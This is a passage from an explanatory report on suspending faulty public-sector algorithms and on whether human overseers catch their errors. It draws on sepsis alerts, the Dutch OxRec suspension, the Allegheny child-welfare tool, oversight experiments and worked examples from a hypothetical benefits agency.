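Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether alerts had really increased. They compared the three weeks before each hospital group's first Covid-19 case with the three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day therefore more than doubled, from 9% to 21%.

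The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. They point out that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed an alert. They also note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that hospitals had built their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis. The committee therefore had good reason to act without waiting for proof that accuracy had fallen.

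A fixed trigger might have been slightly faster. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9–10%. It reached 11% in the second week of the pandemic and 15% in the third. A trigger set at 12%, for example, would have gone off by the end of the third week, at most about a week before the hospital acted. This is a rough comparison, since the percentages are averages for 24 hospitals and it is easy to choose a good trigger in hindsight. Still, the nurses noticed the problem almost as quickly as a well-chosen trigger would have, without anyone having to foresee a pandemic.

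An agency can use both methods if it treats its triggers as a minimum. The analyst must act when a trigger goes off and may act when none has. For that discretion to work, caseworkers need somebody to report their suspicions to, as the nurses evidently had.

### What a delay costs

Suppose precision at the example agency drops from 48% to 40% on the day after an audit, which adds 80 wrong flags a week. With an audit every four weeks, the analyst finds out four weeks later. She then needs two weeks to confirm the result and obtain a decision. By that time the fall in precision has affected up to

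(4 + 2) weeks × 80 people = 480 people.

The drop could just as easily happen right before an audit. If every day is equally likely, the average wait for the next audit is two weeks and the average number affected is 320. Caseworkers will override some of the wrong flags, so fewer than 480 people will receive a demand for money.

However, the calculation assumes the first audit detects the drop, and an audit of 300 flags would do so only about four times in five. If the first audit misses the drop and the next one detects it, the delay grows from six weeks to ten and the number affected rises to 800.

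The agency can shorten either part of the delay. Auditing every two weeks would cut the maximum from 480 to 320, but it would double the work of the experienced caseworkers who do the audits. Taking one week instead of two to confirm a problem and decide what to do would cut the maximum to 400. This option requires less extra work, because much of that time is probably spent waiting for a meeting or working out who is allowed to decide.

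The agency could also hold back all letters while the analyst confirms the result. If precision really is 40%, none of the 1,200 people the system wrongly flags in those two weeks will get a letter before the decision. If the alarm is false, 960 justified demands will go out up to two weeks late. Hearing about an overpayment in June rather than May does a claimant little harm, so I expect most agencies to find the hold worthwhile.

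### The Dutch suspension of OxRec

The suspension of the OxRec algorithm is a recent government case with a documented decision. Staff at the three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service have to use OxRec when they advise prosecutors, courts and prisons. They use it about 44,000 times a year, according to the news agency ANP's *Inspectie berispt reclassering om algoritme over recidivekans*.

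One fault was that the software swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who were not in prison. Another was a wrong value for drug problems, 0.512 instead of 0.571. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid estimated from computer simulations that a correct version would have put about 21% of people in a different risk category for general reoffending, usually a higher one. For violent reoffending, the figure was about 6%.

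The inspectorate warned the boards of the three organisations in July 2025. Its report advised them to repair the faults as soon as possible and, if that would take long, to suspend OxRec. The inspectorate had not studied how a suspension would affect the work, and the service expected it to cause serious operational problems. In the autumn the service corrected the swapped formulas but kept using the algorithm. It suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026.

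An MP asked why this had not happened sooner. The state secretary replied in writing that the service first had to make new working arrangements for many staff, and that pausing responsibly any earlier had not seemed possible (Struijs and Van Bruggen, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). That may well be true, but an internal memo confirms that 12 February was also the day the inspectorate's report became public (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, 2026).

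Staff used OxRec 44,000 times a year, or roughly 25,000 times between the warning and the suspension. If 21% of those results were in the wrong category, about 5,000 people were affected. The true number is probably lower, because the service corrected one of the faults partway through. Nobody knows how many of the wrong results changed the advice a court received.

The decision to pause the use of OxRec was fairly thorough. According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, the probation service made the decision in consultation with the prosecution service, the courts and the prison service. In the meantime, staff would continue to use a structured questionnaire and their professional judgement, and a second person would check the advice. The service would resume using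 OxRec only after it had made all the improvements, including a full check of the software. It would also investigate whether two of the inputs, neighbourhood and income, lead to discrimination. The state secretary promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

### A written stop procedure

Much of what the probation service had to work out after the warning could have been settled years earlier. A stop procedure for the example agency could fit on one page:

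- **Trigger:** If an audit of 300 flags contains 127 or fewer correct ones, the senior caseworker holds back all letters and the analyst audits another 300 within a week. If the two samples together contain 263 or fewer correct flags out of 600, the agency suspends the system. The analyst may also suspend it without a trigger if she has other evidence of serious harm.
- **Person with authority:** The analyst decides, and does not need anyone's approval first.
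- **Deputy:** The compliance officer decides if the analyst is away or does not respond within four hours.
- **Fallback:** Caseworkers choose claims to investigate with the checklist that the agency used before it bought the system.
- **Notices:** The analyst informs caseworkers, managers and the provider on the same day. The agency writes to claimants who have already received a demand that may be wrong, and pauses collection from them.
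- **Conditions for restart:** The team knows the cause, the repaired system passes a test on old claims, and a new audit shows that precision has recovered. The analyst and the compliance officer both have to agree.

The trigger adds the two samples together because requiring 127 or fewer correct flags in each of two separate audits would catch a real fall to 40% only about two times in three (0.81 × 0.81). With the combined count, a second audit rarely overturns a true alarm, so the chance of catching the fall stays close to four in five.

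A suspended system produces no flags for the audit before the restart. The provider can solve this by running the system in the background, so that the analyst can sample its flags but no caseworker acts on them.

Some laws also require an agency to suspend a system or report a serious incident to a regulator, in which case the procedure should name the regulator and the deadline. The procedure needs extra steps for AI agents, because an agent may be halfway through a series of actions when someone stops it.

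### Guidance on responding to incidents

Advice on AI incidents tends to focus on who is in charge. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system and accept responsibility when things go wrong, and that agencies should set up escalation procedures before deployment. For hospitals, *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, recommends a governance committee whose members understand both the AI system and its clinical use, and regular monitoring together with the developer. Wong and colleagues say that any health system that uses alerts is responsible for being able to assess and disable them quickly.

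The Dutch inspectorate is more specific about what to do after the immediate danger has passed. It asked the probation service to verify the software after every change, to validate and retrain OxRec periodically, and to report on its progress every six months. Verifying the software is particularly good advice, because comparing it with the published formula would have revealed the wrong drug value in 2018. All this guidance is plausible, but it is based on experience and argument rather than on comparing organisations that followed it with others that did not.

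Computer-security teams, which have been handling incidents for longer, usually contain the damage first, then remove the cause, restore the service and review what happened. An agency can follow the same order for an AI system, but it should save the evidence before anyone repairs the software. This evidence includes the version in use, its settings, the data it received and the score it gave each claim. If an engineer overwrites the old version while fixing the fault, it may be impossible to find out whom the fault affected.

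### Why a fallback decays

When the example agency bought its system, every caseworker knew how to pick out suspicious claims without it. If a fifth of them leave each year, only about half of those caseworkers will remain after three years, and their replacements will never have done the work by hand. The old checklist may also be out of date, because nobody had a reason to revise it when the income rules changed. If the agency used the system to justify cutting posts, it may also have too few people for manual work, even if all of them can do it.

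Staff can lose confidence as well as skill. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that an internal podcast at the probation service had told staff that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. When the service suspended OxRec, it had to rely on their judgement. The podcast does not prove that this judgement had got worse, but an organisation that expects to fall back on its staff's judgement should not teach them to distrust it.

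The remedy is practice. On one day a month, the example agency could have a few caseworkers select claims by the checklist without seeing the flags, rotating the duty among all caseworkers. Managers would learn how many claims a person can handle this way, and caseworkers would notice which checklist items no longer match the law. The exercise takes some working time, but caseworkers would also find a few of the overpayments that the system misses.

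### Reopening past decisions

Stopping a system does not correct wrong decisions that people have already received. After the six-week delay in the earlier calculation, the example agency has 6,000 flags to consider, of which about 3,600 are wrong. The fall in precision caused 480 of these errors, and the other 3,120 would have occurred anyway. The records do not distinguish the two groups, so the agency has to review every flag that led to a demand for money.

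The search is much smaller if the analyst knows the cause. If the fault affects only the employer with the unusual wage format, six weeks of wrong flags amount to 360 claims, which the agency can list in an afternoon. But the fault may have begun before the audit detected it. If precision fell suddenly, the analyst can reasonably start the search from the last good audit, but if the system has always misread the wage format, she should search back to the first day of use.

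It is fairer for the agency to reopen the cases without waiting for claimants to ask, beginning with people who are repaying money now. Inviting claimants to request a review would be cheaper, but it would miss the people who paid without complaint.

A decision is harder to reopen when the algorithm was only one influence on a person's judgement. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, like the state secretary in answers to parliament, holds that nobody can establish afterwards whether the faults in OxRec led to different advice, because the advice always rested on a human judgement that cannot be reconstructed. This is a fair point about proof, but the service may still be able to act. If it still has the answers that staff entered, it can calculate the correct scores, identify the people whose risk category changes, and reassess those whose cases are still open.

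Better records would make the task easier next time. Probation staff are supposed to form their own judgement first and use OxRec as a "mirror" at the end. If they recorded their risk estimate before and after seeing the score, a reviewer could find the cases in which a wrong score had changed somebody's mind. Caseworkers at the example agency could do the same for a sample of claims.

A review can also find errors that favoured the person concerned. Most of the wrong OxRec scores were too low, so a corrected score would often count against the offender. Similarly, a benefits agency that reopens old claims will find overpayments it missed. The agency should decide beforehand whether to pursue them. Many claimants will not cooperate with a review if they suspect it could leave them owing more.

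## Do human overseers catch the system's errors?

The example agency's caseworkers open 1,000 flagged claims a week, and 520 of those flags are wrong. If a caseworker accepts a wrong flag, somebody who owes nothing gets a demand for money, and if she overrides a correct one, the agency fails to recover an overpayment that the system had found. Review is worth having only if the errors it removes outweigh the errors it adds.

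### Oversight as signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how well people pick out the cases that matter from many similar ones, such as an aircraft on a noisy radar screen. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Calculating how well a reviewer does this requires two numbers, the share of wrong outputs that she catches (d) and the share of right outputs that she overturns (f).

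If d is 70% and f is 10% at the example agency, the caseworkers catch 364 of the 520 wrong flags and miss 156. They also overturn 48 of the 480 right flags. Review cuts the weekly errors from 520 to 156 + 48 = 204.

Now suppose the agency buys a much better system, which also raises 1,000 flags but gets only 20 wrong. The same caseworkers catch 14 of the 20 and miss six, but they also overturn 98 of the 980 correct flags. The agency ends up with 104 errors, about five times the 20 it would have had without any review.

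### The break-even error rate

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong before review. After review, the share of errors is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The first term is the wrong outputs that the reviewer missed, and the second is the right ones she overturned. Review reduces the number of errors if this sum is smaller than e, which simplifies to

e > f / (d + f).

With d = 70% and f = 10%, the break-even error rate is 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5%. Review therefore helps a great deal with the agency's present system, which is wrong in 52% of its flags, but does harm with the better system, which is wrong in 2%.

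This assumes that all errors are equally serious, which few people would accept for benefits. A wrong demand can push a claimant into debt, while a missed overpayment costs the agency some money. With the better system, the caseworkers protect 14 people from wrong demands but miss 98 overpayments, or seven for each person protected. An agency that considers one wrong demand worse than seven missed overpayments should keep the review. If a wrong demand counts w times as much as a missed overpayment, the break-even rate falls to f / (wd + f), which is 2% for w = 7.

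The calculation also assumes that caseworkers behave the same way whatever system they check, but a reviewer can become more or less ready to override. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The table below uses the standard version of the theory, holds ability constant at the level implied by 70% and 10%, and changes only the readiness.

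| Readiness to override | Wrong flags caught (d) | Right flags overturned (f) | Errors, present system | Errors, better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0% | 0% | 520 | 20 |
| Very reluctant | 10.5% | 0.1% | 466 | 19 |
| As assumed above | 70% | 10% | 204 | 104 |
| More suspicious | 82.8% | 19.5% | 183 | 195 |
| Overrides everything | 100% | 100% | 480 | 980 |

Caseworkers using the present system should be slightly more suspicious than they are. With the better system, even the ideal degree of reluctance would remove only one error in 20, which hardly justifies reading 1,000 files. The last row shows that discarding every flag from the present system would also reduce the number of errors, because the system is so imprecise. The fall from 520 in the first example is therefore weak evidence of the caseworkers' skill.

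The agency can measure d and f with the audit it already runs. A random sample of 300 flags would contain about 156 wrong and 144 right ones, and the analyst can look up what the caseworkers decided on each. The margin of error would be about seven percentage points for d and five for f. The break-even rate could then lie between roughly 6% and 19%, a range narrow enough to show that review helps with the present system.

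She should not rely on the override rate alone. In the first example, the caseworkers override 412 of 1,000 flags. If they picked those 412 at random, the override rate would be the same, but about 504 errors would remain instead of 204.

### Trusting the system too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to two types of error. In an error of commission, a caseworker sends a demand because the system flagged the claim, although the payslips in the file show that the claimant was paid correctly. In an error of omission, she overlooks a suspicious claim because the system did not flag it. The example agency's procedure practically builds in errors of omission, because only the analyst opens unflagged claims.

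The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that researchers have studied the two tendencies in different kinds of work. Most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, for instance in cockpits and hospitals, where a person could in principle find the correct answer. Aversion appears mostly in forecasting, such as predicting sales or students' grades, where even the best forecaster is often wrong, so people see many mistakes.

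Government overseers sometimes accept a system's errors and sometimes override its recommendations. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research on London police officers using live facial recognition, who judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode risk scores that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so detained more people than the scores advised.

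Automation bias lowers d and aversion raises f, as defined above. An agency that counters automation bias by telling staff to trust the system less will probably get more aversion, and vice versa. It can reduce both only if staff become better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Changing what participants learned before the task, or how the screen presented the information, significantly changed how well they found errors.

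### Long hours of passive watching

People also get worse at noticing things when they watch for a long time and little happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. People searching for targets also tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare.

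This makes reviewing a good system even less promising than the break-even formula suggests. If ten caseworkers share the better system's 1,000 flags, each will see about two wrong ones a week. They would probably no longer catch 70% of them.

The effect should be strongest for a caseworker on the loop, where letters go out unless she objects, because her attention can wander without anybody noticing. A caseworker who has to approve each letter must at least open the claim, although she may come to click "approve" out of habit. Half of the present system's flags are wrong, which has the advantage of reminding caseworkers that it makes mistakes.

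### Child-welfare workers who saw faulty scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from a real government office, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that summarises a family's records in a risk score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

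The county later discovered that a glitch had been feeding the tool wrong data, often a zero instead of a count of earlier events. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly off. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, so they could also see how decisions changed when the county began using the tool.

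The workers took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% if it was not. The investigators who then visited the families agreed with the workers, accepting for services more than half of the cases whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

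The workers were much worse at noticing scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the mandatory labels given by mistake, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels, by not sending those reports for investigation. The comparison is rough, because a worker may have a good reason to drop a case with a correct score, and the need for a supervisor's approval discouraged all overrides. Still, this half of the result is more relevant to the example agency, whose caseworkers are meant to catch claims that the system rates as more suspicious than they are.

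The workers who caught the errors also had information that the tool lacked. The glitch corrupted the tool's data but not the county's own database, which the workers could consult, and they had heard the call. They might have done worse if the tool had produced a bad result from correct data, but the study can't show whether they would have. In the example agency, the employer's unusual wage format causes the same kind of fault as the glitch, and a caseworker with the payslip in front of her has a good chance of spotting it.

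At first, all the workers had experience making decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that this helped them and ask whether staff who joined later would do as well. Staff turnover may therefore weaken an agency's review of flags as well as its fallback.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. They searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 results. They expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that they could combine measures such as accuracy and quality ratings. On this scale, 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

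| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The right comparison depends on what the agency could do instead. If the law or common decency rules out a fully automatic decision, the realistic alternative is a caseworker without the system, so the first row is the relevant one. The last two rows are relevant if the agency wants to know whether its reviewers improve on the system's own decisions.

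Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier set of experiments in which an AI system was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. In recognising fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, so their involvement raised the error rate from 27% to 31%. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. To cut the error rate from 27% to 10%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Human involvement had opposite effects in the two tasks because participants could recognise the AI's mistakes about birds but not about reviews. As Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

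The type of task also made a difference. When choosing between fixed options, as a caseworker does with a flag, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When creating something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19, but that estimate rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's output and displaying its confidence, made no significant difference on average.

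The averages should be read with caution. The results varied enormously, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of the variation. Many participants were students or online workers with nothing at stake. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the whole decision. Only three experiments divided the work beforehand so that the person and the AI each did the part they were better at. These showed a gain, but they produced only four results, which are too few to rely on. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) mentions that accuracy also rose in certain tasks when the system proposed a short list and the person had to choose from it.

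The experiments are also getting old. Researchers published them between January 2020 and June 2023, and agencies can now buy far more capable systems. If the pattern in the table still holds, reviewing should become harder, because reviewers will outperform the system on fewer tasks. Reviewers would still have an advantage when they have information the system lacks, however capable it becomes.

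### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

Overseers are poor at catching discrimination, probably because it often can't be seen in a single case the way a wrong amount on a letter can. A rejected loan application may look reasonable until somebody compares it with a hundred others.

In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The system either discriminated or had been programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow its advice in both cases, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less biased choices, but participants' own prejudices still affected their decisions. In interviews afterwards, professionals prioritised their company's interests over fairness.

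Dutch experiments tested reviewers for bias. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. But whatever the source, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, who also did not favour the algorithm over the expert. This time the researchers did not find the bias against minority teachers, possibly because a recent national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made officials more careful.

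These results compare trust in a machine with trust in an expert, so they don't contradict the evidence of automation bias. A caseworker who accepts everything from both shows no special deference to the machine but still catches no errors. The selective pattern is closer to the alternative to automation bias that Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) discuss, in which officials stick to the conclusion they already prefer. Such officials would override mainly the outputs they dislike, so an agency could see a healthy override rate while its overseers made decisions less fair.

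Disagreement about fairness also makes it harder to measure whether overseers catch errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's standard. An overseer may let the result stand because she trusts the system too much, or because she thinks the standard is unsuitable for such small numbers. Unless there is agreement on whether the result is unfair, nobody can say whether she missed an error.

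### Why the findings clash

People corrected a system's errors in the child-welfare study and the bird experiment, but failed to in the hotel-review study and the Joint Research Centre's experiment. This seems to depend mainly on whether the reviewer can find the right answer without relying on the system. The hotline workers had the call and the database, and the participants who classified birds could rely on their own eyesight. A person who reads a fake review has nothing to compare it with, and a bank employee looking at one application can't see how the system treats women in general.

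By this standard the example agency is in a fairly good position, because the file usually shows whether a claimant was overpaid. A caseworker with half an hour and the payslips could plausibly reach a d of 70% or more. Her job would be much harder if the system predicted which claimants will commit fraud next year, because she couldn't look up the answer or expect to forecast better than the system.

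### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all of them wrongly assume people are able to oversee algorithms.

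Green finds rules against purely automated decisions the easiest to dismiss, since an agency can satisfy their wording by having somebody click a button. He considers discretion not much better, because people tend to override the system in the wrong cases. Policy documents that call for meaningful oversight broadly expect an overseer to be free to disagree with the system, to understand it, and not to rely on it too heavily. Green replies that judges already have the freedom to disagree and often use it badly. He cites studies in which explanations made people trust incorrect recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check.

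An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to check the machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this underlying problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Green thinks that judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green then argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless, because it makes a bad system look safe. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, so it required judges to use their discretion and not let the score determine the sentence. Green finds this incoherent because the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, telling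 judges to be careful does not make it accurate. Such oversight also lets leaders and vendors shift blame to the person overseeing the system.

In place of such rules he proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before it may use it for important decisions. The agency would publish a report that answers two questions:

- **Should an algorithm be involved at all?** Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, should be forbidden outright. For the rest, it depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm may largely take over a decision that follows clear rules. An untrustworthy one should have no part in a decision that needs judgement. In the cases between, people should decide, with an algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps them.
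- **Can people oversee it?** The agency would test this in experiments before adoption, first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would do the work. It would also plan how to monitor their overrides afterwards.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could invite public comments, as they do for new regulations.

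The example agency would struggle to pass. Rules determine whether a claim was overpaid, but 52% of the system's flags are wrong. That makes the system untrustworthy, so the agency would need evidence that caseworkers do better with it than without it.

### How well the argument holds up

Green's claim about ability is too general. He mentions the child-welfare study as an exception, but the later figures from Vaccaro and colleagues show a pattern in the exceptions. People improved on the AI when they were better than it at the task, and otherwise made results worse. There is also a tension between Green's description of many government algorithms as full of errors and the irony of automation, which applies to machines that outperform their overseers. Under the break-even formula, review of a poor system probably removes more errors than it adds.

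Green has a good answer to this, that an agency should repair a poor system or stop using it. Even with a d of 70%, the example agency sends 156 wrong demands a week, or about 8,000 a year. A manager could truthfully report that caseworkers catch most of the errors, and people would probably think the system is much better than it is. An overseer who catches errors can therefore contribute to false assurance as easily as one who misses them. However, Green supports this part of the argument with cases and reasoning, and does not measure how oversight rules affect what agencies buy.

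*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* accepts much of the criticism but calls the research results mixed. It argues that for oversight to work, the overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, and suitable intentions. This fits the evidence rather well. The hotline workers had the facts and most of the power, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment seem to have lacked both the facts and suitable intentions. An agency can check these conditions in advance, which would be part of the justification that Green wants.

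Johann Laux agrees that overseers are unreliable, but argues that democracies have long dealt with unreliable officials by institutionalising distrust, for example by making officials give reasons and having others review their work. He argues that AI oversight should likewise be designed on the assumption that overseers will fail. In the framework by Gaube, Laux and colleagues, oversight is one of several layers of protection because it cannot deal with every risk. The framework also distinguishes three levels of ambition for oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and having the overseer and system perform better together than either could alone. An overseer who cannot achieve the third may still be useful for taking over when the system fails.

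The disagreement is smaller than it looks, partly because Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular output. His criticism therefore applies to the example agency's caseworkers but not to the analyst, who works from audit results and does not have to judge whether a single flag is right. The analyst's work depends much less on the ability that Green says people lack, and he recommends something similar when he says agencies should monitor overrides.

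His proposal has not had a comparable test. He offers no evidence that public approval leads to better systems, and a city council reading an agency's report depends on the agency's own figures. The requirement to test the reviewers first is much easier to defend. Before it signs a contract, the example agency could give its caseworkers 300 old claims with known answers, show them the system's flags, and work out d and f. The caseworkers would know they were being watched and would probably take more care than usual, so the agency should treat the result as the best it can hope for.

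## What do overseers need in order to do the job?

A caseworker at the example agency has a fair chance of spotting a wrong flag, because the claimant's file usually contains the right answer. But she also needs time to read the file, and her decision has to affect the outcome. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues set out such requirements in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and conclude that an overseer can do this if she has power over the outcome, adequate knowledge, self-control and intentions that fit the role.

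### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

Power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer who can only watch lacks this power, as does one whose means of intervening don't work, such as a broken stop button. For example, a caseworker might correctly mark a flag as wrong, but the claimant still gets a demand letter because the printing software reads only the original list of flags.

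Knowledge means understanding the situation well enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. A caseworker who can see the payslips and knows the income rules probably understands enough, even if she doesn't know how the system calculates its score. If her screen shows only a name and the words "high risk", she has no basis for disagreeing.

Self-control means that an overseer can choose a course of action and follow it through. People may lack it when they are exhausted, or when their work is dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. A caseworker who has opened 60 files since morning might look at a payslip that clears the claimant and still click "approve".

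An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. If her agency ranks caseworkers by the money they recover, she gains by letting doubtful flags through. The more power an overseer with bad intentions has, the more harm she can do. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overturns outputs that rank people of colour highly.

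The conditions do not specify how much of each quality is enough, because that depends on the work. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need the ability to disregard its advice and report problems. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding what is missing than for certifying that oversight works.

They also affect blame, because on this account a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had the power, knowledge and self-control to change it. An agency that gives a caseworker too little time to read a file can't fairly hold her responsible for what she missed. Overseers seem to see it similarly. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responsibility in oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between their actions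 and a drone crash.

### Finding out why somebody missed an error

To repair the agency's oversight, a manager needs more specific questions. Gaube and colleagues ask three about monitoring: is the right information available, does the overseer notice it, and does she interpret it correctly?

The employer's unusual wage format produces 60 wrong flags a week, and caseworkers may fail to correct them for different reasons. One caseworker accepts a flag because the payslip is in another computer system, which she needs access to. A second has the payslip on her screen but overlooks the word "monthly" at the bottom of the page, so a better layout would help her. A third notices that the payslip doesn't match the system but concludes that the claimant has been hiding income. He needs to learn how the system misreads wages.

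All three errors look the same in the agency's records, which show only that a caseworker accepted a wrong flag. The analyst can tell them apart by asking the caseworkers in about 20 recent examples what they saw and how they interpreted it. They are more likely to answer honestly if their managers don't use the answers against them.

The same conversation can show whether anyone recognised the error but lacked the authority or the means to correct it. More training would not help a caseworker who knew the result was wrong but could not override it because overrides need a supervisor and she was on leave.

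### How many people the work takes

Suppose a caseworker needs 15 minutes for an average flag. Some are obvious within five minutes, and difficult ones take half an hour or more. The weekly workload is

1,000 flags × 15 minutes = 250 hours,

or 6.7 people who each work 37.5 hours a week. That assumes they never take leave, fall ill, attend a meeting or go on a course. If these leave 30 hours a week for reviewing, the agency needs 8.3 people.

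| Average time per flag | Hours a week | People at 37.5 hours | People at 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.75 minutes | 112.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 15 minutes | 250 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 13.3 | 16.7 |

With only three people, each flag gets less than seven minutes, even if they spend the whole week on reviews. A person would still decide on every flag, and the agency's official procedure would not have changed.

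Three people who take 15 minutes per flag can review 450 a week. It would be more honest for the agency to accept that limit and either drop the other 550 flags without sending a demand or raise the threshold so that the system flags fewer claims. Either way, it recovers less money. If it lets the unread flags wait, 2,200 will have built up after four weeks, and caseworkers will be under pressure to hurry.

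A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. With 1,000 outputs a week and 15 minutes per review, the difference is 24 hours of review a week. Presumably the second system was better at flagging its doubtful outputs. An agency should therefore ask a vendor how well the system's confidence scores separate right outputs from wrong ones.

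Some systems need an overseer at night as well, for instance if they approve emergency payments at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed round the clock takes

168 / 30 = 5.6 people.

A lone overseer with little to do at 4 a.m. is also likely to lose concentration. If the payments can wait until morning, switching the system off overnight is cheaper and probably safer.

### What overseers say about the work

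Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops where twelve psychologists and computer scientists, all with experience of marking, were asked to oversee an AI system that marks student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing the result with the AI's. They later agreed that this was inefficient, and several said they felt frustrated, bored or useless. One had a better time because they looked for students whom the AI might wrongly fail. Another felt guilty about taking points away from students, even when the AI had been too generous. An overseer who feels this guilt may look harder for marks that are too low than for marks that are too high.

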